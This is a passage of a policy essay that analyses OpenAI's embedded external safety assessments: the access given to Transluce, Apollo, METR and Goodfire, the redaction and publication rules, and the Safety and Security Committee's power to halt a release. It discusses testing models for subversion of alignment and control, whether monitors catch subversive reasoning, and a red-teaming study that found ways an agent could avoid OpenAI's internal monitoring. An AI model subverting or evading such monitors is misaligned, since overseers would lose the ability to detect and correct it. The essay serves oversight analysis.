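Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted findings.

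These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025. Assessors then needed the company's written approval to publish, and even the contract's terms were confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions in the table. Outsiders will be able to see which requests OpenAI refused, which is more than most evaluators in the earlier cases could disclose.

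### What can't be published

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds no problem in three released models but serious deception in the internal one. Its public report could describe only the released models. That report would read the same if the internal model were fine, so it would provide no evidence about that model either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Transluce may say that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what was missing.

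This is a serious gap because harm from models in internal use was one of the main reasons for moving assessors inside. OpenAI has a plausible motive for the restriction, since results about an unreleased model could show competitors what it is working on. It could protect most of that information by delaying publication until it releases the model, or until a set deadline if it never does.

Apollo's rule on employees limits how it can use what they say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI formally confirmed it, or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, which OpenAI would have to let it see. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would not know whether the statement was false, confidential or just embarrassing.

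The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't repeat rumours. But conversations are one of the few ways to learn what written records leave out. Such omissions misled the surveillance court in the Carter Page case.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, even if the employee approaches Apollo first. This makes it hard for a worried employee to raise a concern in private. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that there is a process for turning what they learn informally into official statements.

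### Goodfire's role and ties

Goodfire's work is closer to engineering than to judging. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't commit Goodfire to giving outsiders a verdict. If Goodfire later had to judge a model it had helped to fix, it would also be judging its own work.

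Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI more recently considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

An investor that competes with OpenAI might gain from a harsh report, while a firm hoping for another offer from OpenAI would have a reason to write a favorable one. Goodfire's refusal of such a large offer suggests that it is not eager to sell. Nothing suggests that either tie has affected its work, but readers of its findings should know about both. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists OpenAI's protocols, which include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

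### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dismissal may incline him to judge harshly, but few people have seen as much of how OpenAI treats its evaluators. Mowshowitz is more positive. He considers the partners credible and their work valuable, and welcomes it as something nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he agrees that it doesn't fulfil the September promise.

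The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce hopes to return for a more complete assessment in early 2027, which gives it a reason to describe the arrangement favourably. This makes its criticism more convincing than the same criticism from an outsider.

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had already asked in September for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff.

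Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argued that the assessors are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims. Giving people only the access a task requires is a normal security practice, and it limits the damage if an assessor's account is hacked. But an assessor looking for an unknown problem often can't say in advance which records would reveal it. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request.

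Apollo's access became the subject of a public dispute less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision publicly while talks continued.

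Chen used the word "initial," and OpenAI had described its list of materials as access for the first of two stages, so both statements could be true if OpenAI planned to start with a small part of one training run and add more later. But Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims it had assigned to Apollo. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said even the pilot's original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

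### What the assessments could show

Apollo is supposed to test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it aligned or under control:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If Apollo saw only one part of one model's training, it could test the first claim only for that part, and it could not test the claim about internal use.

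The careful judge's approval lowers the risk less if the judge sees only part of a model's development. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe, and the problem is equally likely to arise in any part of development. If the judge sees only a quarter of development, it passes 20% of the unsafe models whose problem lies in that quarter and 99% of the other unsafe models. Its false-pass rate rises to about 79%, and the risk after a pass is 8.2%, not much below the initial 10%. The judge would have to see about two thirds of development to bring the risk below the 5% limit in the earlier example.

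Even complete access would leave some of the claims hard to prove. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but finding none would only set an upper limit on how common such attempts could be. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempt, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 attempts in a million tasks. If Apollo recognised only half of the attempts it read, the limit would double to 0.2%.

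As Brookings put it, access is not evidence. For example, outsiders learn little from the fact that an assessor read thousands of transcripts unless they know how it chose them and how often it would have noticed a problem. Apollo could measure the detection rate by mixing in transcripts from models that researchers had trained to be subversive.

The claims also need more precise wording to work as criteria set in advance. OpenAI could state how often a monitor must detect subversive reasoning, how many false alarms it may raise, and which tests count as strong. Otherwise, if Apollo found that a monitor catches 70% of cases, OpenAI could call the reasoning detectable, Apollo could disagree, and neither would be clearly wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessments aim to verify or refute developers' safety claims, which works best if both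 sides agree beforehand on what would refute a claim.

OpenAI specified that METR will examine its largest training run so far, which leaves the company less room to choose one that looked clean. METR will also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's account of what went wrong. But it will see samples from a single run, and a clean result would be weak evidence about other runs or about how staff use the finished model.

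Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests, not certify its models. Even a very favourable report would mean only that the tests can detect certain kinds of bad behaviour. Readers would still need to know how the newest models scored on them.

### Power to publish and power to block

Apollo warned in its principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's terms let it publish a finding and take it to the board committee, but OpenAI decides whether to stop a training run or delay a release in response.

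Publication can still change a company's behaviour. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, described several ways an AI agent could avoid it. When the testing began, OpenAI was monitoring none of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that the test contributed, though OpenAI may have planned the change anyway.

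That fix probably cost OpenAI much less than cancelling a release would. In the earlier example, a safe release was worth 1 and an unsafe one did 19 units of harm, of which the developer bore only 4. If an assessor found that the risk was 15%, releasing the model would harm society by 2 units on average but benefit the developer by 0.25. A published warning would prevent the release only if the bad publicity harmed the developer by more than 0.25. An assessor with the power to block the release could prevent it however little the publicity harmed the developer.

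Redactions matter more when publishing is the assessor's only power, because a warning without its evidence is easier to dismiss. Timing matters too. Transluce's six weeks will end in January, and OpenAI will receive the report before the public does. It is sensible to give OpenAI time to fix security holes before attackers hear of them, but OpenAI could train or release another model in the meantime. A report that isn't tied to a particular decision can also arrive after the relevant decisions have been made.

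A finding would most likely lead to a halt through the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The announcement did not mention training runs, and Transluce does not describe any duty for the committee to respond to its findings.

The committee's independence is also open to question. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who became the committee's chair in 2024. Most of the people above the committee would therefore weigh a warning against their duties to the company, though the overlap doesn't show that the committee would ignore one.

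There are good arguments against giving each assessor a veto. An assessor can raise a false alarm, as UK AISI's auditors did. A developer would also have a stronger reason to choose lenient assessors and show them as little as possible. And a private group that could halt a company's main product would itself need someone to hold it to account.

The committee could hold the veto instead. If an assessor reported that it had refuted a safety claim or lacked the access to test one, the release would by default wait until the committee published its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI would then have less to gain from refusing access, because refusing would delay its release.

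OpenAI has already done part of this voluntarily. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, outside assessors reviewed its tests of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. But those recommendations concerned its methods, and OpenAI has not committed to doing the same if assessors find that a model should not be released.

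The question is more pressing because OpenAI offers outside assessors as an alternative to public oversight. Faisal reports that the company has resisted government-led evaluation, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most capable models. But a government could hire the same experts and give them legal powers to demand evidence and stop a release. The European Commission already has similar powers.
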